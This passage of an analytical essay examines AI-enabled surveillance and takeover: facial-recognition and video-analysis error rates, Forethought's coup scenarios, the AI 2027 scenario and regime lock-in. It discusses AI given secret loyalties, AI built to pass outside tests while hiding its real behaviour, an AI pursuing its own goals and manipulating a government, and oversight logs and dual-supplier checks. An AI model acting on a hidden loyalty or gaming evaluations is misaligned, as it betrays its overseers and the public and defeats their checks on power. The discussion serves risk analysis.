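| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 153,000 |
| Essex, 2023–25 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 383,000 |
| London railway stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 330,000 |

All these rates are far lower than the 0.1 per cent in the Australian campaigners' example, and lower than 1 in 10,000, but still much higher than 1 in 3.65 million. At the Western Australian rate, scanning everyone in the world once a day would produce about 52,000 false alerts a day.

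More than 99 per cent of the facial recognition alerts on London's streets were correct, largely because wanted people are fairly common there. About one passer-by in 1,450 set off a correct alert. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records that over six hours in Ilford, in east London, cameras scanned about 18,300 faces and raised 12 alerts, all of them correct, and seven led to arrests.

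The railway trial had almost the same false alert rate, but its only alert in the first four months was wrong. British Transport Police (2026) was looking for people who had committed serious offences, and hardly any seem to have walked past the cameras. By September, the force had scanned more than 500,000 faces and spent £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). If London's street cameras had been looking for people as rare as Bostrom's plotters, 3 million faces would have included about three of them, compared with ten false alerts.

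Most of these figures come from the police. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports an even better result for fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with one false alert among more than 470,000 people. But Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that the force had not released its full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the number.

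Street trials also cannot show how many wanted people the software missed, because nobody knows who they were. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured both kinds of error. It used video from 2022 of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, walking past cameras in London and Cardiff among ordinary crowds, about ten times each. The software compared them with a list of roughly 180,000 police photographs. At a setting that some police forces have used, it recognized the volunteers on 89 per cent of their walks when the list included their pictures.

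In ordinary use, the software would probably miss more than the remaining 11 per cent. The volunteers' pictures were taken on the same day as the video, and the organizers had asked them not to look down at their phones. A wanted person's photograph on the list might be ten years old, and the person might wear a cap to avoid being recognized.

When the volunteers' pictures were not on the list, the software raised seven false alerts in about 4,000 walks, all for the same three people. The false alert rate is proportional to the length of the list, so the laboratory expects about one false alert in 5,700 walks with a list of 18,000 pictures. That is about 50 times the rate London's police have recorded with a list of similar length. But London uses different software and settings, and a rate based on three people is very uncertain.

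Operators can reduce false alerts by requiring a closer match, but then the software misses more people. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 50 to 60 cut false alerts from 21 to two but also cut recognition from 92 to 87 per cent. Where operators set the threshold would depend on whether they care more about stopping every plotter or about not bothering innocent people.

Total surveillance would also require a list of everyone. A list of all 70 million people in Britain would be about 4,000 times as long as London's. If false matches increased in proportion, about one passer-by in 70 would resemble a stranger on the list closely enough to trigger a match. Most people would resemble their own picture even more closely, so the mistakes would mainly affect people the software failed to recognize. A government could correct many of these mistakes by checking whose phone was nearby.

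The errors affect some groups more than others. In the laboratory's test, with the threshold at 45 and the full list, the software wrongly flagged Black women on 5 per cent of their walks and white women on none. At 55, the software gave too few false alerts to compare groups, and the laboratory judged it fair. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found the same pattern in 2019 in a much larger test of 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100.

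Eight of London's ten false alerts involved Black people. The police said the sample was too small for the imbalance to be statistically significant, but that is hard to accept. Even if 40 per cent of the people who passed the cameras had been Black, about three times the Black share of London's population, there would be only about a 1 in 80 chance of eight or more of the ten false alerts involving Black people. The make-up of the watchlist might explain the imbalance.

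### Behavior on video

Preventive policing needs software that can recognize what people are doing as well as who they are. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that intelligence officers can now search video for things they describe in ordinary words, such as two men handing a bag to each other, someone who has changed clothes several times in a day, or a recently repainted car. A European official whose country uses such a tool called it "the holy grail of surveillance". Schneier's post gives no error rates.

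Such a tool can be useful for searches long before it is accurate enough to raise alarms. An officer who already suspects somebody can spend an hour looking through 50 clips the software has found and discard the 45 that are wrong. If the same software checked each of the 100 million cameras in Patel's estimate every ten seconds, it would make 864 billion judgments a day. One mistake in a million would produce 864,000 false alarms a day.

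Even software that never misread a picture would raise many false alarms, because most behavior that looks suspicious is innocent. In a city of 10 million people where each person hands somebody a bag once a week, software could correctly detect about 1.4 million handoffs a day, almost none of them connected to a plot.

Published tests of video analysis are less encouraging than those of facial recognition. City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests* reports that software wrongly flagged children as potential offenders in earlier trials on the London Underground, which, despite the headline, did not use facial recognition. One of those trials, at Willesden Green station, produced more than 44,000 alerts in about a year, and the software mistook children following their parents through the ticket gates for fare dodgers.

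In January 2025 a committee appointed by the French government reported on software that monitored crowds and stations around the time of the Paris Olympics. Its performance varied greatly with the task and the position of the camera. It was fairly good at detecting people in closed areas, but of some 270 alerts about abandoned objects at railway stations, only 21 were relevant. It did not reliably distinguish luggage from benches and cleaning equipment.

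Those systems were built for a few fixed tasks. General AI models can judge a much wider range of events, but they had clear weaknesses in 2025. Xinyi Zhao and colleagues tested several on SmartHome-Bench, a set of 1,203 clips from home security cameras, and found that they often failed to tell unusual events from ordinary ones. Giving the models explicit rules and having them check their own answers improved accuracy by almost 12 per cent. Models have advanced a lot since then, so the scores are out of date. Unusual events are also much more common in the benchmark than in real life, so even a high score would be weak evidence that a model would raise few false alarms in practice.

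Gun detection software from the company Omnilert made errors at two American schools in 2025. In January it failed to detect the gun of a student who opened fire at a school in Nashville, because he was not close enough to a camera. In October it identified a teenager's crisp packet as a gun at a school near Baltimore. Security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal didn't realize this and reported it, and armed police handcuffed the boy.

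### Errors that a dictator can accept

A government can suppress dissent with much less accurate software than it would need to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of the people it is looking for and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. In a country of 50 million where one person in 20 opposes the government, it would find 2 million opponents and flag 950,000 loyal citizens, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be right. If the same detector looked for plotters, and one person in a million was a plotter, it would find 40 of the 50 and flag about a million innocent people. The ten plotters it missed could destroy ten cities, whereas a dictator can survive half a million undetected opponents.

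A regime that rules by fear may not mind arresting innocent people, because an arrest can frighten the neighbors whether or not the prisoner did anything. In July 1937 the Soviet secret police gave each region quotas of people to shoot or send to camps, and local officers filled the quotas with little regard for guilt.

There is a limit to how inaccurate monitoring can be, because people have little reason to obey if obedience does not protect them. With the detector above, an opponent is 40 times as likely as a loyal citizen to be flagged. If it caught 30 per cent of opponents and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of everyone else, an opponent would be only one and a half times as likely to be flagged, and would gain little by keeping quiet. A dictator who fears a coup also has to worry about missing someone, since one disloyal general may be enough to carry it out. But there are few generals,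 so the dictator can have people watch each of them.

### What a feared ruler can find out

Fear also makes it harder for a ruler to tell who is really loyal, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. Another economist, Timur Kuran, argued that the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone because many people had hidden their opposition, so neither the governments nor the opponents themselves knew how many opponents there were.

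AI could ease the problem by using evidence that is harder to fake than public praise. A citizen who applauds a speech may later complain to his wife, stop buying the party newspaper or move his savings abroad, and software can detect all of these. It can also compare millions of people, so the ruler may learn that a town is unhappy even if no resident has clearly said so.

But the software has to learn from examples what disloyalty looks like, and repression makes those examples scarce. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma". In an experiment with data on Chinese censorship, Yang found that AI censored less accurately when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. The drop was larger during crises, when people suddenly wrote what they really thought, and adding more data of the same kind did not easily fix it. Data from freer countries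 did help, so a dictator may benefit from open speech in those countries.

A ruler could watch in secret so that people keep talking, but then the surveillance wouldn't frighten them. Schneier and Penney warn on Schneier on Security about self-censorship, but people censor themselves only if they know or suspect they are being watched, and they then reveal less. A ruler can try to combine open and secret surveillance, for instance by putting cameras in the streets and secretly reading private messages, until arrests based on those messages reveal that they are being read.

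Local officials can hide or exaggerate trouble by changing the threshold at which the software reports disloyalty. A ruler can avoid this by running the software centrally on the original recordings, but then depends on the few technicians who choose the settings.

Better information also does little for a ruler who ignores it. In 1989 the Stasi sent East Germany's leaders reports of widespread discontent, even among party members, but the leaders did little until hundreds of thousands of people were in the streets.

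## Surveillance in scenarios of an AI-enabled coup

A ruler can use surveillance to find out who is planning a protest, but still needs people to stop it. On 9 October 1989, thousands of armed East German police and soldiers stood ready in Leipzig but let about 70,000 demonstrators march through the city. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published by the research organization Forethought in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this kind of check on power.

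Tokson worries that automation would leave fewer police officers and analysts to refuse orders or leak secrets. Davidson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to soldiers, civil servants and ordinary workers, and conclude that a small group or even one person could seize power in an established democracy. Their argument is mainly about obedience and only secondarily about surveillance.

Refusing an order can matter even when someone else carries it out. One of the report's examples is from 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do so, and a third official obeyed. The resignations turned the dismissal into a national scandal. Software that followed the president's instructions would have dismissed the prosecutor at once, without any resignations.

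A new ruler also needs the rest of society to keep working. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that coup leaders in Ghana eventually handed power to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with them. He thinks rulers with powerful enough AI could use it to replace people who wouldn't cooperate.

### Three ways to do without supporters

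One of the three risk factors Davidson and colleagues describe is "singular loyalty", where AI systems openly put one leader's orders first. In their example, a country that feels threatened by a rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. Its engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never decide which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

An AI system with a "secret loyalty" appears to serve its owner but works for someone else. The head of an AI company could tell the company's AI workforce to build a secretly loyal next generation, which would then build the same loyalty into its successors. Eventually the army might buy robots that such systems had designed.

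"Exclusive access" means that a few people control AI far better than anyone else's at things like hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

Davidson told AXRP that military AI loyal to one person could be enough for a coup. A president would not need a brilliant plan, because it is obvious how a loyal robot army could be used. Davidson finds it much less clear that exclusive access to advanced AI would be enough without loyal AI in the government or army, and he expects a leader with such access to use it mainly to get loyal AI installed there.

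Secret loyalties are more useful to company executives than to a president, who can demand loyalty openly. They are also the hardest to arrange. The plotters would have to hide the training records from their own colleagues, and someone might discover the loyalty years later by testing an old copy of the AI with better methods. A modern army also uses hundreds of different systems, and Davidson doubts that anyone could be sure of controlling them all.

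Filan suggested as another obstacle that a company able to give AI a secret loyalty should worry that the AI already has secret goals of its own. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company could teach its AI to pass outsiders' tests while keeping better tests for itself. But he agreed that a company with this worry would be slower to put its AI into the army.

For surveillance, singular loyalty probably matters most. A head of state already commands the agencies that hold the data, and the people who work there are part of what stands in the way. Davidson says officials with ethical standards don't want to support "really awful surveillance", and that a leader could replace them with AI that has far fewer qualms.

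### Powers that governments lack the staff to use

Davidson and colleagues discuss surveillance mainly as a form of state capacity, meaning how much a government can get done. Governments often have legal powers they barely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labor would let them use these powers fully. They name expanded surveillance and selective enforcement of the law against political opponents as possible results.

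Suppose a tax office is allowed to audit anyone but has enough staff to check only one return in 200. A president who wants it to audit 5,000 critics has to take hundreds of auditors off other work, and one of them will probably talk to a newspaper. With AI, the office could audit the whole country and pursue only the critics. Parliament would not have to pass a new law, and each audit might be justified.

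Selective enforcement is hard to prevent by training AI to obey the law, the first rule the report recommends, because the abuse lies in the choice of targets. A copy of the AI that handles one tax return can't see who else is under investigation. The report therefore adds a rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests. It also notes that some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions, and recommends that AI companies keep logs and review them for patterns.

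Forethought's later piece, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, points out that government contracts often require the company to retain no data, which would leave the company with nothing to review. It proposes that the government log its own use of AI, treat the logs as federal records, and have software flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. It also argues that AI is in principle easier to audit than human staff, because it reasons in writing and creates records automatically. That advantage holds only if the leader can't delete the records or choose who reads them.

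Surveillance is much more prominent in this later piece, where it is one of four areas of concern, along with the military, intelligence and punitive law enforcement. Forethought warns that cheap data processing could let a government prosecute its enemies on an unprecedented scale. This would do damage even if no coup followed and elections went ahead as usual, because an opposition whose leaders spend all their time in court is weak.

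Davidson described a related problem on AXRP when asked about countries that are already autocratic. He considered selling them AI with built-in limits against helping to concentrate power, but noted that a surveillance state consists of many narrowly defined tasks. Transcribing a call or matching a face looks the same whether the customer is an airline or a secret police force, so the AI would have little reason to refuse.

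### The executive coup, step by step

The report describes surveillance most concretely in its illustration of an "executive coup", in which an elected head of state gradually removes all the checks on his power. Davidson's main historical example is Venezuela, whose rulers did this without advanced AI. The country was a healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century, but most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020.

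Davidson and colleagues tell their story in enough detail that readers can work out how much each step depends on surveillance, though they don't state this themselves.

| What the head of state does | Surveillance of the public | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Puts all advanced AI development under a new agency, citing national security | Dispensable | He needs legal authority and political support |
| Gains sole personal access to AI that is superhuman at strategy, persuasion and law | Dispensable | Access depends on who controls the agency |
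| Wins landslide elections with carefully targeted messages | Helpful | Personal data makes it easier to tailor a message |
| Watches the population and takes selected opponents to court | Necessary, but only for the opponents | Prosecutors need evidence against particular people |
| Launches a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers | Dispensable | The attack needs hacking skill, though watching insiders would help to keep it secret |
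| Dissolves the legislature and replaces it with his own body | Helpful | He gets early warning of protests and mutinies |

The election step relies mostly on persuasion. Davidson told AXRP about an experiment in which AI posted arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI researched each person first and invented emotional stories to suit them. Speaking from memory, Davidson said its results were close to the top percentile of human users. This suggests that personal data would help a campaign, but people who have asked to hear the other side are much easier to persuade than voters who haven't.

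A government can bring court cases against its opponents with far less than total surveillance. A few thousand legislators, judges, editors, officers and donors can block a head of state, and governments have investigated such people for centuries. AI makes these investigations cheaper and leaves fewer witnesses. Watching everyone would also let a government find opponents whom nobody yet suspects, but false alarms are most common in such searches.

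The last step depends on what soldiers and officials expect one another to do. Davidson relies on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, which argues that soldiers want to be on the winning side and avoid bloodshed. A small part of the army can therefore carry out a coup if it makes everyone else believe the coup has already succeeded, for instance by seizing the radio station and announcing victory. Even if nine out of ten officers dislike the new ruler, each has to guess what the others think because asking is dangerous.

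Surveillance would make this worse for the officers. A ruler who read their messages would know how many of them were unhappy, which the officers themselves would not know, and could arrest the first few who started to ask around. Again, this would require closely watching several thousand people rather than a whole country.

Surveillance matters less if the army consists of loyal robots, because a ruler who can quickly disperse any protest has less need to know beforehand who will attend. Davidson expects that a president with such an army would ignore the courts and the legislature more and more openly, use the robots to clear away protesters, and jail officials who refused to go along. Surveillance matters most to a ruler whose soldiers and police are still human, because crowds may win them over, and it is safer to arrest the organizers before a crowd forms.

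Forethought similarly concludes that privacy tools such as secure messaging could matter a lot when a leader slowly erodes the checks on power, but would not help against a sudden takeover with advanced weapons. The tools make it harder to find and coerce organizers early, though plotters could use them too.

Once in power, the new ruler again relies mainly on replacing people with AI, in the report's account. Strikes lose their force if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler can even replace the allies who helped with the coup. Taxes on AI companies might also bring in so much money that the ruler no longer needs a prosperous population. Surveillance would still be useful against the few people who could tamper with the AI, whether or not such a regime could last indefinitely.

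### The AI that the scenario requires

Davidson and colleagues assume AI that outperforms top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons development. In 2025, they wrote that many researchers and company leaders thought this plausible within five or ten years. They also cited a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median dates for human-level AI ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition. Those dates now look too late, at least for hacking. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* describes how Anthropic engineers could wake up to find that the company's Claude Mythos model had produced "a complete, working exploit".

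But the necessary skills probably won't all arrive together. Davidson told AXRP that he expects strategic planning to come later than coding or mathematics, because a computer can check answers in those two fields. Nobody can rerun a constitutional crisis to see which plan works best. A superhuman political strategist is therefore one of the more demanding things the executive coup requires.

Surveillance is one of the least demanding parts of an AI-enabled coup, since existing models can do most of it. A government could therefore start watching its opponents and taking them to court years before it had AI capable of planning a coup. By the time it had such AI, the courts and newspapers that might have resisted could be much weaker.

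The report also assumes a very large AI workforce. It cites a forecast that the largest AI company will have enough chips by 2030 for about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as a brain, those chips could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers. Each can work all 8,760 hours of the year, whereas an average American works about 1,800.

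Even at the low end of the range, a million copies of the AI would do the work of almost 5 million people. That is about two and a half times the 1.9 million staff that a secret police on the Stasi's scale would need in the United States. The top of the range is 10,000 times higher, so the estimate is very uncertain, but this hardly matters for surveillance because the low end already exceeds the staff needed.

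However, copies of a program can't search a flat or arrest anyone. In the report, robots would do this physical work. The report cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and could cost less than $1 after mass production. It also says that robots need much more technical progress before they can match people at every task. Until then, a government that watches everyone still needs police officers who are willing to carry out searches and arrests.

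### Why others might fail to stop it

The scenario also requires governments to deploy many AI systems with weak safeguards. Davidson and colleagues expect militaries to automate for fear of falling behind their rivals, and civilian agencies to automate for better service, lower costs or more obedient staff. They expect scrutiny to be weakest during a war or other emergency. Some of this is already happening. Forethought notes that the American military has reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

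Filan asked on AXRP why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop a would-be dictator. Davidson replied that a president decides which software runs on the government's machines, and that only the government's systems have legal authority. A citizen's AI might be just as clever, but it could only analyze and advise. This limit also applies to surveillance, since a citizen with an excellent AI still can't demand a phone company's records.

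The law may be a weaker obstacle to a coup than it seems. Davidson believes the US Constitution is meant to limit the president's control over the armed forces, but he isn't sure its text forbids a robot army that obeys the president, because the framers never imagined one. American soldiers today are strongly committed to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, but robots would have that commitment only if somebody built it in.

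One company's AI could control a robot while another company's AI had the power to switch it off, so a plotter would have to corrupt both. An intelligence agency could similarly have one company's AI review the searches that another's ran. Using two suppliers in this way would guard against secret loyalties, but it would do little against a president who openly ordered both companies to comply.

Filan also worried that AI could follow the law too faithfully. The United States exists because some British subjects broke the law, and an army of law-abiding machines would have stopped them. Davidson admitted that he hadn't thought much about how often lawbreaking had led to good results. Schneier and Penney have the same concern about surveillance that catches every minor offence. If a government combined such surveillance with law-abiding robots, people would have very little opportunity for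 disobedience of any kind.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". He based it on two uncertain steps with a 40 per cent chance each, although those multiply to 16 per cent. He then wondered whether the estimate should be higher, because a coup could come through either a president or a company. The estimate has no end date and covers coups with and without surveillance.

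### After Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but withheld it from the public because it was so good at hacking. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave a version to dozens of organizations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, to help them find and repair flaws in their software. OpenAI was not among them and was reportedly about six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. For a while, a few people had something close to the exclusive access that Davidson and his colleagues had warned about.

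*How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the model Mythos makes some kinds of coup more plausible because fewer people would be needed to disrupt a country at a decisive moment. It also argues that Mythos makes one of the report's other scenarios feel more like a near-term threat. In that scenario, a president hacks the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law.

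That claim goes too far, since the scenario also requires an army that depends on robots, which Mythos did nothing to bring about. A reader who claimed hacking experience replied that people with ordinary tools can already break into important systems, and that the break-in is rarely the decisive part. The post is more convincing about who controls access. A private company decided which organizations could protect themselves first, and no law or public body set the criteria.

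The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also objects to the restrictions, arguing that they concentrate power over AI in a few Silicon Valley companies while work on making society's systems more secure is underfunded. Yet Glasswing is close to what Davidson and colleagues had recommended a year earlier, which was to give powerful hacking AI to those who secure critical systems before everyone else. They worried that a group with sole access to such AI could use it to take power, but also that making it available to everyone would give it to terrorists and hostile states.

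The restriction turned out to be short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use in June 2026, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. But safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so the public did not get everything that Anthropic's staff had.

AI that finds flaws in software would also help a government make spyware, though none of these reassessments is about surveillance. Forethought notes that a recent executive order gives parts of the American government access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A month is far too short for the executive coup in the report, but it might be enough time to plant spyware on the phones of a few hundred opponents before phone makers found and fixed the flaws.

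### A committee that watches itself

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with a dated timeline in which the AI of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, takes over its own research and soon far surpasses people. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company races ahead and its AI, which has developed its own goals, eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down, and in April 2028 a small committee ends up in control of a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than any human.

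The summary of AI 2027 warns that people who used superintelligence to seize control could keep power without regard for the law, the public or their former allies, because the AI would be fully loyal. It does not mention surveillance of the public. In the ending where everyone dies, the AI keeps the government on its side through its skill at planning and persuasion, and the people who still oppose it are discredited.

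These scenarios seem to put less emphasis on surveillance because the AI in them is so powerful. A ruler with a superintelligence can persuade most people and overpower the rest. A government with today's AI can do neither, so it has more reason to keep files on its opponents.

In the committee ending, the powerful are the ones under surveillance. The Oversight Committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. Some insiders have fantasized about making the AI secretly loyal to themselves, but none has tried, partly because they fear betrayal and partly because the company has gone back to a type of AI whose reasoning people can read. To stop members from plotting with the AI's help, the committee lets every member, along with their staff and AI assistants, read the logs of everything anyone asks the AI. Ordinary customers'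 conversations are exempt because customers don't have the strongest models.

Because of the rule, no member can secretly consult the AI before the 2028 presidential election, even though it could be the best campaign adviser in the world. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the members support different candidates and some might expose any favoritism, so they agree to give both main parties equal access.

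This is nearly the reverse of the executive coup, in which one man has sole access to the AI and uses it to watch everyone else. The logs protect the committee's members from one another but would not protect the public from a unanimous committee.

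## Whether total surveillance could make a dictatorship permanent

A group that seized power with AI, as in the coup scenarios, would still have to keep it. No totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Communists ruled Russia for 74. Stable totalitarianism is totalitarian rule that lasts indefinitely because the usual causes of collapse no longer operate. Stephen Clare's profile of the problem for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours lists three such causes: war and other outside competition, internal resistance, and failed succession when a leader dies.

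A regime would have to be extremely safe to last for a thousand years. If it had a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, it would survive for about a century on average, but only one such regime in 23,000 would reach its thousandth year. If each of Clare's three causes accounted for a third of that danger and surveillance removed one of them, the chance of lasting a thousand years would rise to only about one in 800. To make a dictatorship permanent, surveillance would have to work against all three causes, or the ruler would need another way to deal with the rest.

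### Caplan's argument about succession

Much of the later writing starts from Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan thinks Orwell's telescreen would make it easier to root out dissent but probably wouldn't make totalitarianism last longer. Stalin and Mao had no telescreens, and both ruled until they died. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid.

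Caplan argues that totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China ended because new leaders no longer wanted it. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave laborers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers work largely for themselves. Mikhail Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms, which brought down the Soviet Union. Caplan rejects the idea that these systems ended because they didn't work, since they were most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good.

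Caplan thinks the leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. High officials were especially likely to see this for themselves. A regime can shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea has, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbors can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so its officials would have no better country to compare theirs with, and it could stagnate safely.

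### What surveillance does about each cause

Closer surveillance of Germans would not have saved Hitler, who lost power because he lost a war. Caplan sees every reason to think that Hitler would have remained dictator for life if he had followed the less aggressive foreign policy his generals favored. Fear also makes such blunders more likely, since people in a totalitarian state hesitate to report a looming disaster when doing so might sound disloyal. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade.

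A regime that wants to be safe from other countries has to dominate them or become impossible to defeat. Clare suggests that the first state with superintelligent AI might achieve this, and could then use surveillance to spot anyone developing technology that threatened it. In this scenario, the state gains its military advantage before it uses surveillance to protect it. Caplan thought it highly implausible that a country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. Recent leads have been short, with OpenAI reportedly only about six months behind Claude Mythos in April 2026. Amodei worries that a lead could still grow, because each generation of AI can help build the next.

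Total surveillance would be most useful against internal resistance, since police could arrest organizers before a crowd formed. But popular resistance has seldom brought down a totalitarian government whose leaders were willing to kill to stay in power. Soviet troops crushed revolts in East Germany in 1953 and in Hungary in 1956. The crowds of 1989 succeeded partly because Gorbachev kept Soviet troops in their barracks, which supports Caplan's view that the important change happened in the leadership. Removing popular resistance would therefore prolong a regime less than one might expect.

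Automation may do more than surveillance to end resistance. In *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours profile updated in December 2025, Hadshar (2025) argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if machines did all the economic and military work, because people would have no valuable labor to withhold and no means of compelling a government. A ruler could then stay in power even if surveillance missed many opponents.

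Succession is the hardest of the three to judge. Caplan wrote that better surveillance would do little to expose the real threat, secret skeptics inside the party. He meant cameras, and thought brain scans might one day do better. AI that could read a few hundred senior officials' messages over several decades is closer to a brain scan than to a camera, though officials who knew about it would be careful what they wrote.

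Gorbachev's rise shows how much such a system might catch. By his account, he told his wife in the garden on the night before he became leader in 1985 that "we can't go on living like this". They didn't discuss serious matters indoors, where someone might be listening. A microphone in the garden would have recorded his doubts hours before his promotion. But the previous leader had died that evening, so there was no ruler to act on the recording. Gorbachev's main patron, Yuri Andropov, had run the Soviet secret police for 15 years and so had better access to its files than almost anyone.

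Surveillance of officials can fail because the people who control it can change their minds too, or use it to advance their own careers. It can also split the elite. After Stalin died in 1953, his colleagues had the former secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria arrested and shot, partly because they feared what he could do to them with the security forces he again controlled. A ruler who alone could search the recordings would have less to fear from someone like Beria, but the problem would return when the ruler died.

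Ordinary dictatorships usually survive the dictator's death. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, in *When Dictators Die* (2016), counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. This is compatible with Caplan's argument, because a party can keep power while giving up on totalitarianism, as China's did after Mao. Caplan notes that authoritarian governments, which mostly want obedience and don't try to remake their citizens, have been quite durable. A dictatorship may be easier to make permanent if the ruler doesn't insist on keeping it totalitarian.

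### A successor that does not change its mind

Caplan's remedies for the succession problem include drugs that extend the ruler's life and genetic tests that keep independent thinkers out of the party. Clare and Hadshar add AI that keeps pursuing the ruler's goals after the ruler dies. In Clare's version, the AI would control the state's army, surveillance and computer security.

Clare calls *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, the most extensive discussion he has seen of whether this could work. It argues that AI able to do all the mental work people do would make it possible to store very detailed goals without loss, and to build institutions that competently pursued them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Such an institution would also need enough power to defend itself against everyone else, which Finnveden, Riedel and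 Shulman think it could have if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up.

Storing the goals is the easy part. An institution could keep five copies in different places and replace any damaged ones at the end of each year. If each copy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage in any year, and the accidents were independent, the institution would lose all five in the same year only once in a quadrillion years on average. People cannot copy themselves, so human institutions change as their members die. An AI institution could also start up an old copy of itself and ask whether that copy approved of recent decisions.

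But perfect storage doesn't guarantee that the regime's behavior stays the same. The AI would have to apply the ruler's goals to situations the ruler never imagined, and two faithful copies might apply them differently. If training gave the AI slightly different goals from the ones the ruler intended, the copies would keep those goals for as long as the regime lasted. Hadshar notes that people who seek power may be less willing to rely on AI if they fear it will turn on them.

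Surveillance is only a secondary part of this scenario. The AI would use it to find anyone who might tamper with the computers or build a rival system, and would have to continue for as long as such people existed. An institution meant to last a million years would need a far lower failure rate than any monitoring system has shown.

### Rival blocs

Amodei argues that a balance of power, which many people hope would prevent a permanent dictatorship, would only stop one country from conquering the others. If several countries each had powerful AI, each could still repress its own population, which would have no such AI to defend itself. He compares this to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which three totalitarian states divide up the world and none can defeat the others. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably prevent conquest, because AI might find a way to locate nuclear submarines,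 or a country might fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment at which to retaliate.

Caplan discussed the same novel and agreed that a few totalitarian states could be very stable if no free countries remained. If part of such a state broke away and liberalized, it would make the others look bad. His argument suggests a gap in Amodei's. If the world were split into a free bloc and an autocratic one, the autocrats might be safe from their subjects, but their successors could still see how people lived in the free bloc.

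AI could reduce the economic cost of isolation. The Soviet Union had to send scientists and diplomats abroad to keep up, and they came back with unfavorable comparisons with life at home. A country whose AI could do research in sealed laboratories might keep pace without letting its officials travel. It would still need chips and the machines that make them, which is one reason Amodei wants democracies to stop selling both to China. He also suggests treating some large-scale surveillance with powerful AI as a crime against humanity and hopes for an international taboo, but a taboo would do little to restrain a bloc that already felt secure.

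AI may also help a regime's opponents. Caplan acknowledges that photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain organize and learn about the outside world. Hadshar thinks competition between AI companies could give ordinary people smarter and smarter models, which might even out differences in ability. A dissident with a good model could write secure software or check official statistics. That would be valuable while a dictatorship was still forming, but once a government controlled the data centers, it could decide who could use the best models. Amodei argues that only AI of comparable power would be an adequate defense.

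Hadshar also suggests that permanent rulers might need less repression. Autocrats restrict speech and torture dissidents partly to protect their own power, so leaders certain to keep it would have no rational reason to do either, though they might still act out of spite or fanaticism. In the fictional scenario that opens the profile, the executives of two AI companies steer an American government council through the advice their systems give it. The executives control what the public hears and have little need to watch it. If power can become permanent in this way, total surveillance may be neither necessary nor sufficient for permanent rule.

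### Caplan's 5 per cent and Clare's 1 per cent

Caplan put a 5 per cent probability on a totalitarian world government arising within the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand more. He admitted this involved guesswork, but thought a number would make disagreements clearer. He also gave estimates conditional on earlier events.

| If this happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
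| No condition | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
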